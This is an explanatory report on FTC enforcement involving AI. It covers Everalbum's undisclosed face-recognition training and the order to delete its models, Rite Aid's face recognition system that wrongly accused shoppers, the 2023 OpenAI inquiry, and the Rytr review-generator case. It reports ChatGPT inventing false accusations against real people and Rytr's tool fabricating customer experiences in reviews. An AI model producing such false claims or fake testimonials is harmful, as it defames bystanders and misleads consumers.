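Everalbum did not give its business customers the photos, but it told users almost nothing about the training. Until April 2019 the only hint in the privacy policy was a line saying that their files might be "used to help improve and train our products". Most of the seven users whom Solon and Farivar interviewed did not know about the training, though Aley thought the policy was clear.

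### The two counts

The first count concerns a July 2018 help article in which Everalbum told users that "when face recognition is turned on", they were letting the company use the face embeddings of people in their photos. A reasonable reader would conclude that face recognition stayed off until they turned it on. That was true in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, where a pop-up had asked users for permission since May 2018. Everywhere else, face recognition was on by default and users could not turn it off until April 2019, so the article misled users there for about nine months.

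A claim must also matter to consumers to count as deceptive, and the FTC had unusually good evidence that this one did. About 300,000 users chose a setting in the pop-up, and roughly a quarter of them turned face recognition off.

The second count concerns deactivated accounts. Everalbum's support staff told users that deactivating an account would "permanently delete all photos and videos" in it, and the company promised in its privacy policy to delete them as soon as possible, with some exceptions. About 36,000 users deactivated their accounts from January 2017 onward, but the company deleted none of their photos or videos until at least October 2019.

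### Why three states got a choice first

Illinois, Texas and Washington all had laws on biometric data (data about physical traits such as faces and fingerprints). Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, concluded that these laws had led Everalbum to take more care with people in those states, while it deceived Americans who lacked such protection. He urged Congress to resist lobbying for a federal privacy law that would override state ones. This was an early part of the dispute over preemption, which Trump's 2025 order later extended to AI.

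Chopra's explanation is convincing, since Everalbum also left the same three states out of its June 2018 dataset. The laws did not work especially fast, though. Illinois had required written consent since 2008, yet Everalbum ran face recognition there by default for the first fifteen months of "Friends". Users in the other states got their choice without any new law, in the same month that NBC News first contacted the company. (Aley denied that NBC's questions had prompted a change to the privacy policy that month.)

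### What Everalbum had to do

The commissioners approved the final order in May 2021 by four votes to none. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* bans further misstatements about personal data and then sets out these steps:

- Before using a person's biometric information to create a face embedding or train a face recognition model, Everalbum must tell that person every purpose it has in mind, somewhere other than the privacy policy, and get express consent.
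- Within 30 days, it had to delete the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to deactivate an account.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to their creation.
- Also within 90 days, it had to delete all "Affected Work Product".

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it was otherwise legally required to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to describe that material and delete it once the requirement ended. The order lasts at least 20 years.

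"Affected Work Product" covers every model or algorithm that the company built, even partly, with biometric information from Ever's users. Biometric information includes ordinary pictures of identifiable faces, so the company must delete a model even if users' photos contributed only slightly to it.

The definition also has no exception for consent. Everalbum could keep the face embedding of a user who clicked "Yes", but it had to delete any model trained on her photos. This includes the technology from August 2019, for which Everalbum had used only photos of people who had turned face recognition on. The rule is less harsh than it looks, because the pop-up asked whether Ever could use face recognition to make albums of "you and your friends" and did not mention training or Paravision.

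### An earlier order against Cambridge Analytica

The FTC had made a similar order about eighteen months earlier. In November 2019 its *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company, required the company to destroy "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from improperly collected Facebook data. Several lawyers nevertheless thought that the Everalbum settlement was the first of its kind. Kumayama and Casey (2021), in *AI/ML Algorithms Based on Impermissible Data Risk Deletion*, called it "a first for the FTC", and Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) wrote that it appeared to be the first such settlement.

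Commissioner Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* sets out the facts of the Cambridge Analytica case. In 2014 an app developer, Aleksandr Kogan, worked with the company to survey Facebook users and collect their profile data. The app promised users that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook IDs. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used it, and through them Kogan obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. He trained an algorithm to predict personality from the pages people had "liked", which let him score friends who had never seen the survey. The company wanted the scores to target voters. In July 2019 Kogan and Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, agreed to settlements that also required them to destroy algorithms.

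Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the commissioners ruled against it by default. Their order probably took away nothing the company could still have sold. Everalbum was still in business and selling face recognition, which is probably why the order against it got so much more attention.

### Later uses of the remedy

The FTC next used model deletion in a children's privacy case. In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled charges that their weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. They had to delete the data and any models or algorithms built with it, and pay $1.5 million. The FTC could obtain a fine because Congress had passed a specific statute on children's data that allows penalties for a first offense.

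On May 31, 2023, the FTC announced settlements with two Amazon businesses. It alleged that Ring, which makes home security cameras, had let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. In the other case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely and had failed to fully honor parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid $25 million and accepted limits on building or improving models with data it should have deleted, but unlike Ring, it did not have to delete existing models.

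The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that December also required deletion. In 2024 the FTC required the antivirus company Avast to delete people's web browsing records and the algorithms its subsidiary Jumpshot had derived from them.

The latest example, from 2026, is less direct. In March the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group settled charges that OkCupid had shared users' photos and other data with Clarifai, a face recognition company, despite its privacy promises. The settlement imposed no fine, and HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid action reframes AI training data as a consumer protection issue* describes a 20-year order against misrepresentation, with ten years of closer supervision. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but in April Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted about three million photos and the models trained on them, according to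 The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai had received the photos in 2014, so any commercial advantage from the models may have ended long before the deletion.

### Does deleting the model make sense?

The main argument for the remedy is that without it, a company can pay a fine and keep what it gained. In 2019, Google paid $170 million over children's data on YouTube and Facebook paid $5 billion over privacy violations, but neither had to give up algorithms built with the data, as the JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on technology law, noted. Chopra had voted against both settlements and called Everalbum's an "important course correction". Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared model deletion to making companies hand back money they earned by deception, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms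 Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021).

The argument is even stronger for Everalbum, which faced no fine because it was a first offender. The FTC (2021) explained this to the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group that had complained that there was no penalty. Without model deletion, Everalbum would have lost some stored photos and embeddings and had years of paperwork to do.

The dates in the complaint do not support a direct link between Everalbum's models and either of the false statements the FTC charged, although Chopra wrote that the company was forfeiting "the fruits of its deception". Neither count concerns how the models were trained. The first three datasets date from before the July 2018 help article. Everalbum compiled the fourth after it had given everyone a choice about face recognition, and used only the photos of people who had turned it on. It left deactivated accounts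 out of all four.

The FTC could have added a third count alleging that hiding the training from users was a deceptive omission. It would then have had to show what users expected a photo app to do with their pictures. Everalbum agreed to the order and gave up its right to challenge it in court. A company that fought such an order might have had a decent case. In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations, but destroying an existing model looks more like a penalty for past conduct. WW, Ring and Avast also settled, so no court decided in these cases whether the FTC can order a company to destroy a model.

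Removing a photo's influence from a trained model is also technically difficult, because each training photo slightly changes many of the numbers inside the model and later photos change the same numbers again. The technology blog Pixel Envy asked how anyone could remove illegally acquired material from a finished model. The only sure way is to retrain the model without it. Researchers have proposed dividing the training data among several smaller models, so that a developer can retrain only the one that used a deleted photo. This saves little work when the disputed photos are spread across all of them.

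The FTC avoided the problem by requiring the company to delete the whole model, which is simple but can be disproportionate. If only one training image in a thousand came from Ever, the company would still lose as much as if all of them had. It would also have to know which models had used the photos, so Kumayama and Casey advised companies to keep a "data lineage" for each model, a record of the data that went into it. The order does not clearly cover a new model whose designers used what they had learned from the old one, and it is hard to see how it could.

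Everalbum stayed in business. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement, and it renamed itself Paravision in 2021. In May 2022 Paravision told the FTC that it trained the technology it sold only on public datasets, images of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers required to obtain consent. It also reported that its software ranked among the best in the world in independent tests. The company had apparently replaced its models without losing its place in the market, though retraining must have cost money.

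Outsiders have little way to check that the old models are gone. The World Privacy Forum asked for Paravision's compliance report to be public, and the FTC agreed to release it with redactions. In the report's only sentence on deletion, Paravision affirms that it submitted the required statements on time. It does not list the models it deleted or explain how it found every copy. The FTC can demand records and ask to interview staff, and a false sworn statement is a crime, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. In the earlier Cambridge Analytica case, Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, but Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it.

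## Rite Aid: face recognition that accused the wrong shoppers

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, without telling customers. Employees followed, searched or ejected people whom the software had confused with someone else. The FTC had charged Everalbum with misleading its users, but it had no false statement to charge Rite Aid with. In December 2023 it instead sued on the theory that using an error-prone system without reasonable precautions was unfair. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled the same day, accepting a five-year ban on face recognition in its stores.

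### From a security photo to a phone alert

The system depended on a watchlist, which the FTC (2023) described in its complaint. Store security staff "enrolled" people they believed had stolen or tried to steal, and some people the police were looking for. Most of the pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones, and a few employees photographed a driver's license or a video screen. An entry could also include the person's name, year of birth and supposed offense. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

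Cameras in the stores then tried to capture the face of everyone who came in. The software compared each face with the watchlist and gave any possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' work phones with both pictures and an instruction. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

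For most people on the list, Rite Aid told employees to "Approach and Identify", which meant going up to the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused. For others, employees were told to watch the person, escort a patient to the pharmacy counter, or call 911 immediately.

Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was correct, and to call out the person's name before ejecting them. But as of July 2020 most database entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of times when they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

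### One face in 130 stores

Nobody knows how often the system was wrong, because Rite Aid did not keep track. Its first system had no way to record what came of an alert. The second did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome. They still logged thousands of false matches in those months, and the FTC found signs of many more in the locations of the alerts:

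- Over 5,000 alerts came from stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person.
- Over 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have caused both.
- A single entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Several customers had to leave because of it.

Some of the 5,000 may have been correct, since shoplifters do travel, but it is hard to find a similar explanation for the other two figures. Rite Aid also left bad entries on the list. In May 2020 employees in the Bronx added a picture that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 percent of all alerts across the chain in that period. More than 99 percent of the picture's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of its alerts, and marked every one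 of those a "Bad Match".

Poor pictures contributed to the false matches. Rite Aid's own rules called for even lighting, both ears showing, no glasses and a neutral expression, which are hard to get in a picture of a shoplifter. One employee told a vendor that most of the pictures enrolled from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras performed worst at night, when many of the thefts took place.

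### Why most alerts can be false

Even with good pictures, such a system can produce mostly false alerts, because nearly everyone who walks into a pharmacy is innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, a store has 100,000 visits a month, 100 of them by people on its watchlist. The software recognizes 90 percent of the listed visitors and wrongly matches only 0.5 percent of the others.

| Visits | Number | Share that trigger an alert | Alerts |
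|---|---|---|---|
| By people on the watchlist | 100 | 90% | 90 correct |
| By everyone else | 99,900 | 0.5% | about 500 false |

The software classifies more than 99 percent of visits correctly, but only 90 of its roughly 590 alerts, or about 15 percent, are correct. An employee who trusts the alerts will accuse five or six innocent people for every person who is on the list.

A longer watchlist makes this worse, because the software compares each visitor with every picture on it. If the chance of a false match with any one picture is one in a million, then with 5,000 pictures each innocent visitor has about a one in 200 chance of triggering an alert, which is the 0.5 percent above. If the chain then adds 5,000 people from distant cities, who almost never visit this store, false alerts rise to about 1,000 a month while correct ones stay at 90, so only about 8 percent of alerts are correct.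 Rite Aid's push for enrollments, combined with alerts for people enrolled across the country, would have lowered the share of correct alerts however good its software was.

Even when a high share of alerts are false, a system may do little harm if employees check them well. Most innocent shoppers would never notice the alerts if employees compared the two pictures carefully and dropped the doubtful matches, but Rite Aid's employees had no training in comparing faces.

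### The people it misidentified

In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother later complained to the company that she had missed work because the girl was so upset. In another incident, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they noticed the mistake. Several customers thought employees had stopped them because of their race. One wrote to the company, "I feel different from this experience when I walk into a store now".

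Who faced this risk depended partly on where Rite Aid installed the cameras. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. A Reuters investigation had found the technology in 200 stores, mainly in lower-income neighborhoods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech*. Rite Aid replied that it had chosen stores based on crime statistics and each store's theft history and infrastructure.

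The evidence that the software itself was biased is less direct. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores if they came from stores in mainly Black or Asian areas, or if they were for entries with typically female names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. In its press release, the FTC said that false positives were more likely in stores in those areas, which is a plausible inference. The FTC's *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* cites NIST tests in which many algorithms produced far more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. But the complaint does not give an error rate for any group of Rite Aid's customers, and the company's poor records would have made one hard to calculate.

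### Why the FTC called it unfair

The commissioners unanimously adopted the policy statement on May 18, 2023, according to The National Law Review. The FTC sued Rite Aid seven months later. The statement covers data about people's bodies and behavior, including faces, voices and ways of walking. Part of it applies ordinary deception law to sellers. For example, a company may not call its software unbiased without evidence, or claim an accuracy that holds only for some groups or in the laboratory.

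The longer part covers unfairness and applies to companies that use the technology as well as those that sell it. The commissioners listed failures that would count against a company, such as not assessing foreseeable harm, ignoring known errors, collecting data secretly and not training staff. They also told companies not to assume, without evidence, that having a person check the results makes a system safe. They said a practice could be unfair even if the risk fell mostly on one group, and that companies should consider the practice from that group's point of view.

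Because the statement was only guidance, the FTC would still have to prove in court that a company had violated the statute. Rite Aid had also stopped using face recognition almost three years before the statement came out. The FTC therefore had to argue that Section 5 had required these precautions all along. The complaint lists five that were missing:

- *Considering the risks.* An internal presentation that recommended expanding the program named only one risk: "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".
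- *Testing accuracy before use.* Rite Aid obtained no test results from either vendor, although the first disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract. Nor did it measure false alerts during its initial trial.
- *Enforcing image standards.* It had written rules for pictures but regularly enrolled ones that broke them.
- *Training and supervising staff.* Rite Aid's policy called for an hour or two of training, but it rarely checked that employees had received any. The materials mostly explained how to use the app, and said little or nothing about false matches.
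- *Tracking false alarms.* It did not calculate how often alerts were wrong, or test the system regularly once it was running.

To win on unfairness, the FTC would have had to show a substantial injury that shoppers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The injury was unusual because the complaint does not put a dollar figure on it. In 1980 the commissioners had said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. Much of the harm here was humiliation, but customers also suffered concrete injuries when they were searched, faced the police and lost access to medicine they had come to buy. A false accusation in front of a person's employer can also have lasting consequences.

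The second element, that shoppers could not reasonably avoid the harm, was the easiest to show. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and ordered employees not to reveal it to them or the press. The commissioners had used almost the same example in their policy statement, which said that shoppers cannot avoid a store's secret collection of their biometric data. A sign at the door would have helped Rite Aid's case somewhat, but a customer who needed a prescription might have had no other convenient pharmacy, and she could not have known that she resembled someone on the list.

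The complaint has only one sentence on benefits, an assertion that they did not outweigh the harm. It does not estimate how much theft the cameras prevented or how many employees they protected from violence, though these were Rite Aid's reasons for using them. At trial, the company could have argued that less theft meant lower prices or fewer closed stores. But the FTC had defined the unfair practice as using face recognition "without taking reasonable steps" to deal with false matches. Under that definition, the main benefit to weigh is the money and effort saved by skipping tests and training, which is hard to defend as a benefit to consumers.

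The weakness of this approach is that almost any failure can look unreasonable afterward. *FTC adopts policy statement on biometric data*, a law firm's analysis, pointed out that the agency had traditionally avoided cases that required it to argue that a business decision, "in hindsight, was not optimal". Hindsight is less of a problem with Rite Aid, because its employees complained about false alerts while the system was running. One of its executives also told a vendor that a picture enrolled that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". Employees had orders to contact the police about the person in that picture.

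### What the order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores, pharmacies and online shops. It gives the company 45 days to delete the pictures and any models derived from them, and 60 days to tell other companies that received them to do the same. The FTC had also required deletion in its case against Everalbum.

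Most of the order concerns what Rite Aid would have to do before using any later system that identified or monitored customers by their faces, voices or other physical traits. It would first have to assess the risks in writing, including the risk that errors would affect some groups more than others. It would then have to test the system in conditions like a real store's, on people who had consented, and measure whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability. It would have to repeat the assessment and tests every year, and give employees annual training on matters such as "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

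The watchlist rules directly address what had gone wrong. Rite Aid would need a reasonable basis for enrolling anyone, and at least once a month it would have to find and remove pictures linked to two or more false matches. Under these rules, it would probably have removed the Bronx picture before it caused 1,000 alerts. In most cases, the company could keep biometric data for at most five years.

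Rite Aid would also have to post clear notices about the system in stores and online. It would have to write to people when it enrolled them in the system or took harmful action against them because of an alert, unless safety or the nature of an incident prevented this. The notice would have to explain how to complain. Rite Aid would then have seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to tell the customer whether the match had been wrong and explain why it thought so.

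Finally, the company would have to shut a system down, or never start it, if it lacked sound scientific evidence that the system's results were likely to be accurate. It would also have to do so if it had reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm, including discrimination or severe emotional distress, and had not promptly fixed the problem. The evidence requirement is a change for Rite Aid, which had used the software for years without any such evidence. The order does not set a maximum error rate, so much would depend on what the company and the FTC considered "likely to be accurate".

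### An older order and a bankruptcy

Rite Aid was already under an FTC order when it used face recognition. In 2010 it had settled charges that it failed to protect personal information, after reports that its pharmacies had thrown customers' records into open dumpsters. The order required a thorough data security program, including checks that outside vendors could protect the information Rite Aid gave them. In a second count, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neglected these checks. The company had shared personal information with more than 420 vendors since 2017 but often vetted them by phone without keeping records, and outside assessors had warned it about lapses in 2020 and 2022.

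The 2010 order, which did not concern the accuracy of face recognition, mattered to the face recognition charge mainly for procedural reasons, because the commissioners could replace it with a new version that contained the ban. The settlement therefore required the commissioners to modify the old order, as well as approval from a federal district court.

It also needed a bankruptcy judge's approval, because Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the lawsuit. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but there is an exception for government agencies enforcing their regulations, so the FTC could go ahead. It did not obtain a fine, even for the alleged breach of the 2010 order. Rite Aid's finances may have been part of the reason, since any penalty would have competed with other creditors' claims.

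Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the face recognition allegations. It described the system as a pilot program in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the program before the FTC began investigating. Under the settlement, Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. The program was long and large for a pilot, lasting about eight years and reaching some 200 stores, and the FTC alleged that a much smaller trial had come first. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

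Rite Aid left bankruptcy in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, while the ban was still in force. It never had the chance to show whether a retailer could run face recognition under the FTC's conditions.

### A baseline for other companies?

Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the settlement, wanted other companies to treat the order as "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like", according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. He also read Section 5 as requiring any company that automates important decisions about people's lives to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). On that view, a landlord who screens tenants by algorithm would have to test the algorithm and track its mistakes even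 if no specific statute required this.

A settlement sets no precedent. Another company could ignore the order and argue in court that Section 5 requires much less, and it would not owe penalties merely for doing what Rite Aid had agreed to stop doing. Bedoya's baseline is therefore much better evidence of what the FTC wanted in 2023 than of what the law requires.

The legal theory is less new than the technology. Calling it unfair for a store to act on unreliable face matches is a fairly short step from the FTC's earlier cases. The agency had long treated careless data security as unfair, as in the Wyndham case. In 2017 it also said that Breathometer, which sold a device for measuring blood alcohol, had acted unfairly by keeping quiet after learning that the readings were wrong.

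The Rite Aid case leaves open whether a biased but otherwise careful system would break Section 5. Mondaq's *FTC targets algorithmic discrimination in settlement with Rite Aid* called it the agency's first action over "algorithmic unfairness", meaning the allegedly discriminatory use of AI, but the face recognition count does not mention race or sex. The count rests on the failure to guard against false matches, which would have been just as unfair if the false matches had fallen evenly on everyone. The FTC used the evidence of bias to show who was hurt most.

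When the FTC returned to bias in face recognition in December 2024, it alleged deception instead. It accused the software maker IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its product had no racial or gender bias. That approach depends on a company making claims about the technology, so it doesn't work against a store that says nothing. The agency's 2025 decision to set aside its order against Rytr also suggests more caution about broad theories of liability for AI. Hong (2026) reported in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* that in August 2026 the agency proposed a warning to retailers that use customers' personal data to set individual prices. The proposed warning is about failing to disclose the practice, whereas the central charge against Rite Aid was that it had acted on matches it had no good reason to trust.

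## The FTC's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI and the policing of AI claims

Everalbum and Rite Aid each used AI for one task. In July 2023 the FTC began investigating OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, would write about almost anything, including real people. The agency sent the company a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order for documents, data or testimony. The FTC has never announced a result. Over the same period it brought a series of easier cases against sellers who exaggerated what their AI could do, and in 2026 it opened a second, wider investigation of OpenAI and its competitors.

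### What the FTC asked OpenAI

The Washington Post published the demand on July 13, 2023. It was 20 pages long, with 49 questions and 17 requests for documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken Section 5 in its handling of personal data, and whether it had exposed people to other harms, "including reputational harm".

The FTC was concerned about reputations because ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people. In one answer, it called law professor Jonathan Turley a sexual harasser and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. The FTC also asked about a data leak on March 20, 2023, when a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the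 paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

The FTC did not tie each question to a legal theory, but the likely links are fairly clear.

| Subject | What the FTC wanted to know | Likely theory |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about real people | What complaints OpenAI had received and what it had done about them | Unfairness, since the people described might never have used ChatGPT |
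| Users' trust in the answers | What OpenAI knew about how accurate people thought ChatGPT was | Deception |
| Training data | Where the data came from and how OpenAI dealt with personal information in it | Deception if OpenAI had broken a privacy promise, otherwise unfairness |
| Safety testing | How OpenAI assessed a model's risks before release | Unfairness, or deception if OpenAI had overstated its testing |
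| The March 2023 leak | What caused it, whom it affected and how OpenAI responded | Unfairness through careless security, or deception about security |

The leak was the most familiar subject for the FTC, which had been bringing data security cases for two decades. The false statements would have been much harder to build a case on. OpenAI displayed a warning by the chat box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, so the FTC would have struggled to show that the company had promised users accurate answers. A claim of unfairness fits Turley's situation better, since he could not have avoided an answer that ChatGPT gave to somebody else. But the FTC would still have had to weigh his injury against the benefits of a product that millions of people found useful. It could have challenged only the failure to take reasonable precautions before releasing the chatbot, an approach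 it later used against Rite Aid. It would then have had to say which precautions were reasonable when no developer knew how to stop a language model from inventing things.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, appeared before a House committee on the day of the leak to the Post. She mentioned reports of "libel, defamatory statements, flatly untrue things". Representative Dan Bishop objected that defamation was a matter for state law, and Khan agreed that the FTC did not enforce defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters's suit, partly because the company had warned about errors. That ruling does not bind the FTC, but OpenAI would have relied on the same warnings in a deception case.

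### How a demand works

A company that receives a demand must discuss any difficulties with FTC staff and can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so if the agency has authority over the subject and the material is relevant. A demand is not an accusation that anyone broke the law. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that this one had begun with a leak. He also said that OpenAI was confident it followed the law and would cooperate.

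FTC staff can demand evidence only if a commissioner signs the demand and the full commission has already passed a resolution authorizing that kind of investigation. On November 21, 2023, the commissioners voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, claim to use it or claim to detect it. Since then, staff have needed only one commissioner's signature to demand evidence in an AI case. Before, they also had to fit the case under another resolution or ask for a new vote. The resolution saved time but did not make any new conduct illegal, and the FTC had already sent OpenAI its demand without it.

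The FTC has not announced charges, a settlement or a formal end to the 2023 inquiry. In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump told the agency to review the investigations it had begun under Biden to make sure that they did not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Reed Smith notes. The OpenAI inquiry was an obvious candidate for review, but the FTC has not said what it decided. In September 2025 the agency used a separate power, which lets it study an industry, to order OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about how companion chatbots affect children.

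### Selling AI that does not work

The FTC did much better with ordinary false advertising. In August 2023 it sued the people behind Automators AI, who charged customers tens of thousands of dollars or more to set up and run online stores on Amazon and Walmart. They said they used AI to make the stores more profitable. According to the FTC, most customers never earned back their investment, and the scheme cost customers about $22 million. The owners settled in early 2024 and accepted a lifetime ban on selling business opportunities.

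The FTC would have had much the same case if the owners had credited their profits to something other than AI. It also had a better chance of recovering money than it had against Everalbum, because it charged the owners with breaking its existing rule on business opportunities, and the FTC can sue directly for refunds over a rule violation.

In September 2024 the agency announced five cases as "Operation AI Comply". Three again involved schemes that promised easy income from AI-powered online stores. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. All five commissioners, Republicans and Democrats, supported these four cases, but they split over the fifth, against Rytr.

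Under Ferguson, the FTC continued to bring cases of this kind. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed that its software could identify AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. The FTC said that the figure was 53 percent on general writing, barely better than chance. In August 2026 it issued orders in a case against Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and marketing company. Cox had promoted an "Active Listening" service to advertisers as a way to target people based on what they said near their phones and other devices. Like the others, the case was about a false claim, though Cox would have faced a much more serious case about eavesdropping if the claim had been true.

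In each of these cases the FTC could compare a specific promise with the evidence for it, without having to decide how an AI system ought to behave. California used a similar approach against Tesla's product names.

### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft many kinds of everyday text and had an option for generating customer reviews. The user chose a tone and typed a few words, and the software wrote the review. In the FTC's example, a request containing little more than "dog shampoo" produced a review in which a delighted owner said their dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The FTC said that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

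The commissioners approved the case three to two, on the theories that offering the service was unfair and that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under the second doctrine, a company can be liable for equipping others to mislead people. According to Inside Privacy, the majority argued in the complaint that the review tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials, though it could still sell the rest of its writing assistant.

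Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republicans then in the minority, dissented. On unfairness, they objected that the majority had identified only potential harm and had not properly weighed the tool's benefits, such as saving people time. The statute weakens the first objection because it also covers practices "likely to cause" injury. But the FTC needed some evidence connecting the drafts to reviews that shoppers read, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted one of the drafts.

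On the second theory, Ferguson argued that the tool had lawful uses and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive ones. Someone who has bought a product might want help wording a review, and can correct the draft before posting it. Nearly any chatbot can write a fake review, and Ferguson also worried about general-purpose AI. He warned that the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate "the inputs of speech".

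The majority's best answer is that Rytr had built a separate feature just for writing reviews. A review is supposed to report the writer's own experience, and the software invented one. A satisfied customer who wanted help with the wording would presumably have supplied a few facts, and would not need thousands of drafts.

In December 2025 Ferguson, by then chair, and the only other commissioner voted to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC said that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. This was the agency's first action under the part of Trump's AI Action Plan that required it to reconsider old orders.

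The commissioners also listed three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception, according to Reed Smith:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

Rytr probably did not fit the first two. It had not written a sales pitch for its customers to repeat, and a draft review can be honest once someone has edited it. The third is a closer fit. If a subscriber generates 10,000 reviews, the company has some reason to suspect that not all of them describe real purchases. The FTC had the usage figures but did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, what its heaviest users were doing. The commissioners were therefore probably right that the complaint was inadequate, but a better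 one might have succeeded against Rytr.

This leaves makers of general-purpose tools fairly safe from liability for what users might do with them, at least while Ferguson's view prevails, but less safe once they have evidence that a particular customer is using the tool for fraud. No court reviewed either the 2024 order or its removal, so a later commission could return to the broader theory. The FTC also continued to act against fake reviews. About half an hour after announcing the Rytr decision, it said it had sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations of its rule against fake reviews.

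### When adjusting a model becomes deception

In the Rytr case, Ferguson had wanted the FTC to police only companies' own false claims. The policy statement that the agency proposed in July 2026, as Executive Order 14365 required, formally does so, but it interprets AI companies' claims very broadly. The FTC treats secret steering of a model's output as deception because it thinks companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems are designed to carry out requests as faithfully and accurately as possible.

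The commission's main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The original version required companies to guard against disparate impact. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC thinks the milder 2026 version causes a similar problem, because it may make an AI company liable when a customer's use of its product discriminates.

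Suppose an employer in Denver asks an AI system to rank 200 applicants by how well they are likely to do the job. The developer, worried about liability in Colorado, has trained the system to ignore gaps in work history because women are more likely to have them. The FTC would reason that the employer expected a ranking based only on likely performance, and might have chosen a different product if the developer had disclosed that it was pursuing another aim. On this reasoning, the developer has deceived its customer, and wanting to comply with Colorado law is no defense.

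A company could not obey both Section 5 and a state law that required it to deceive its customers. The FTC therefore says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

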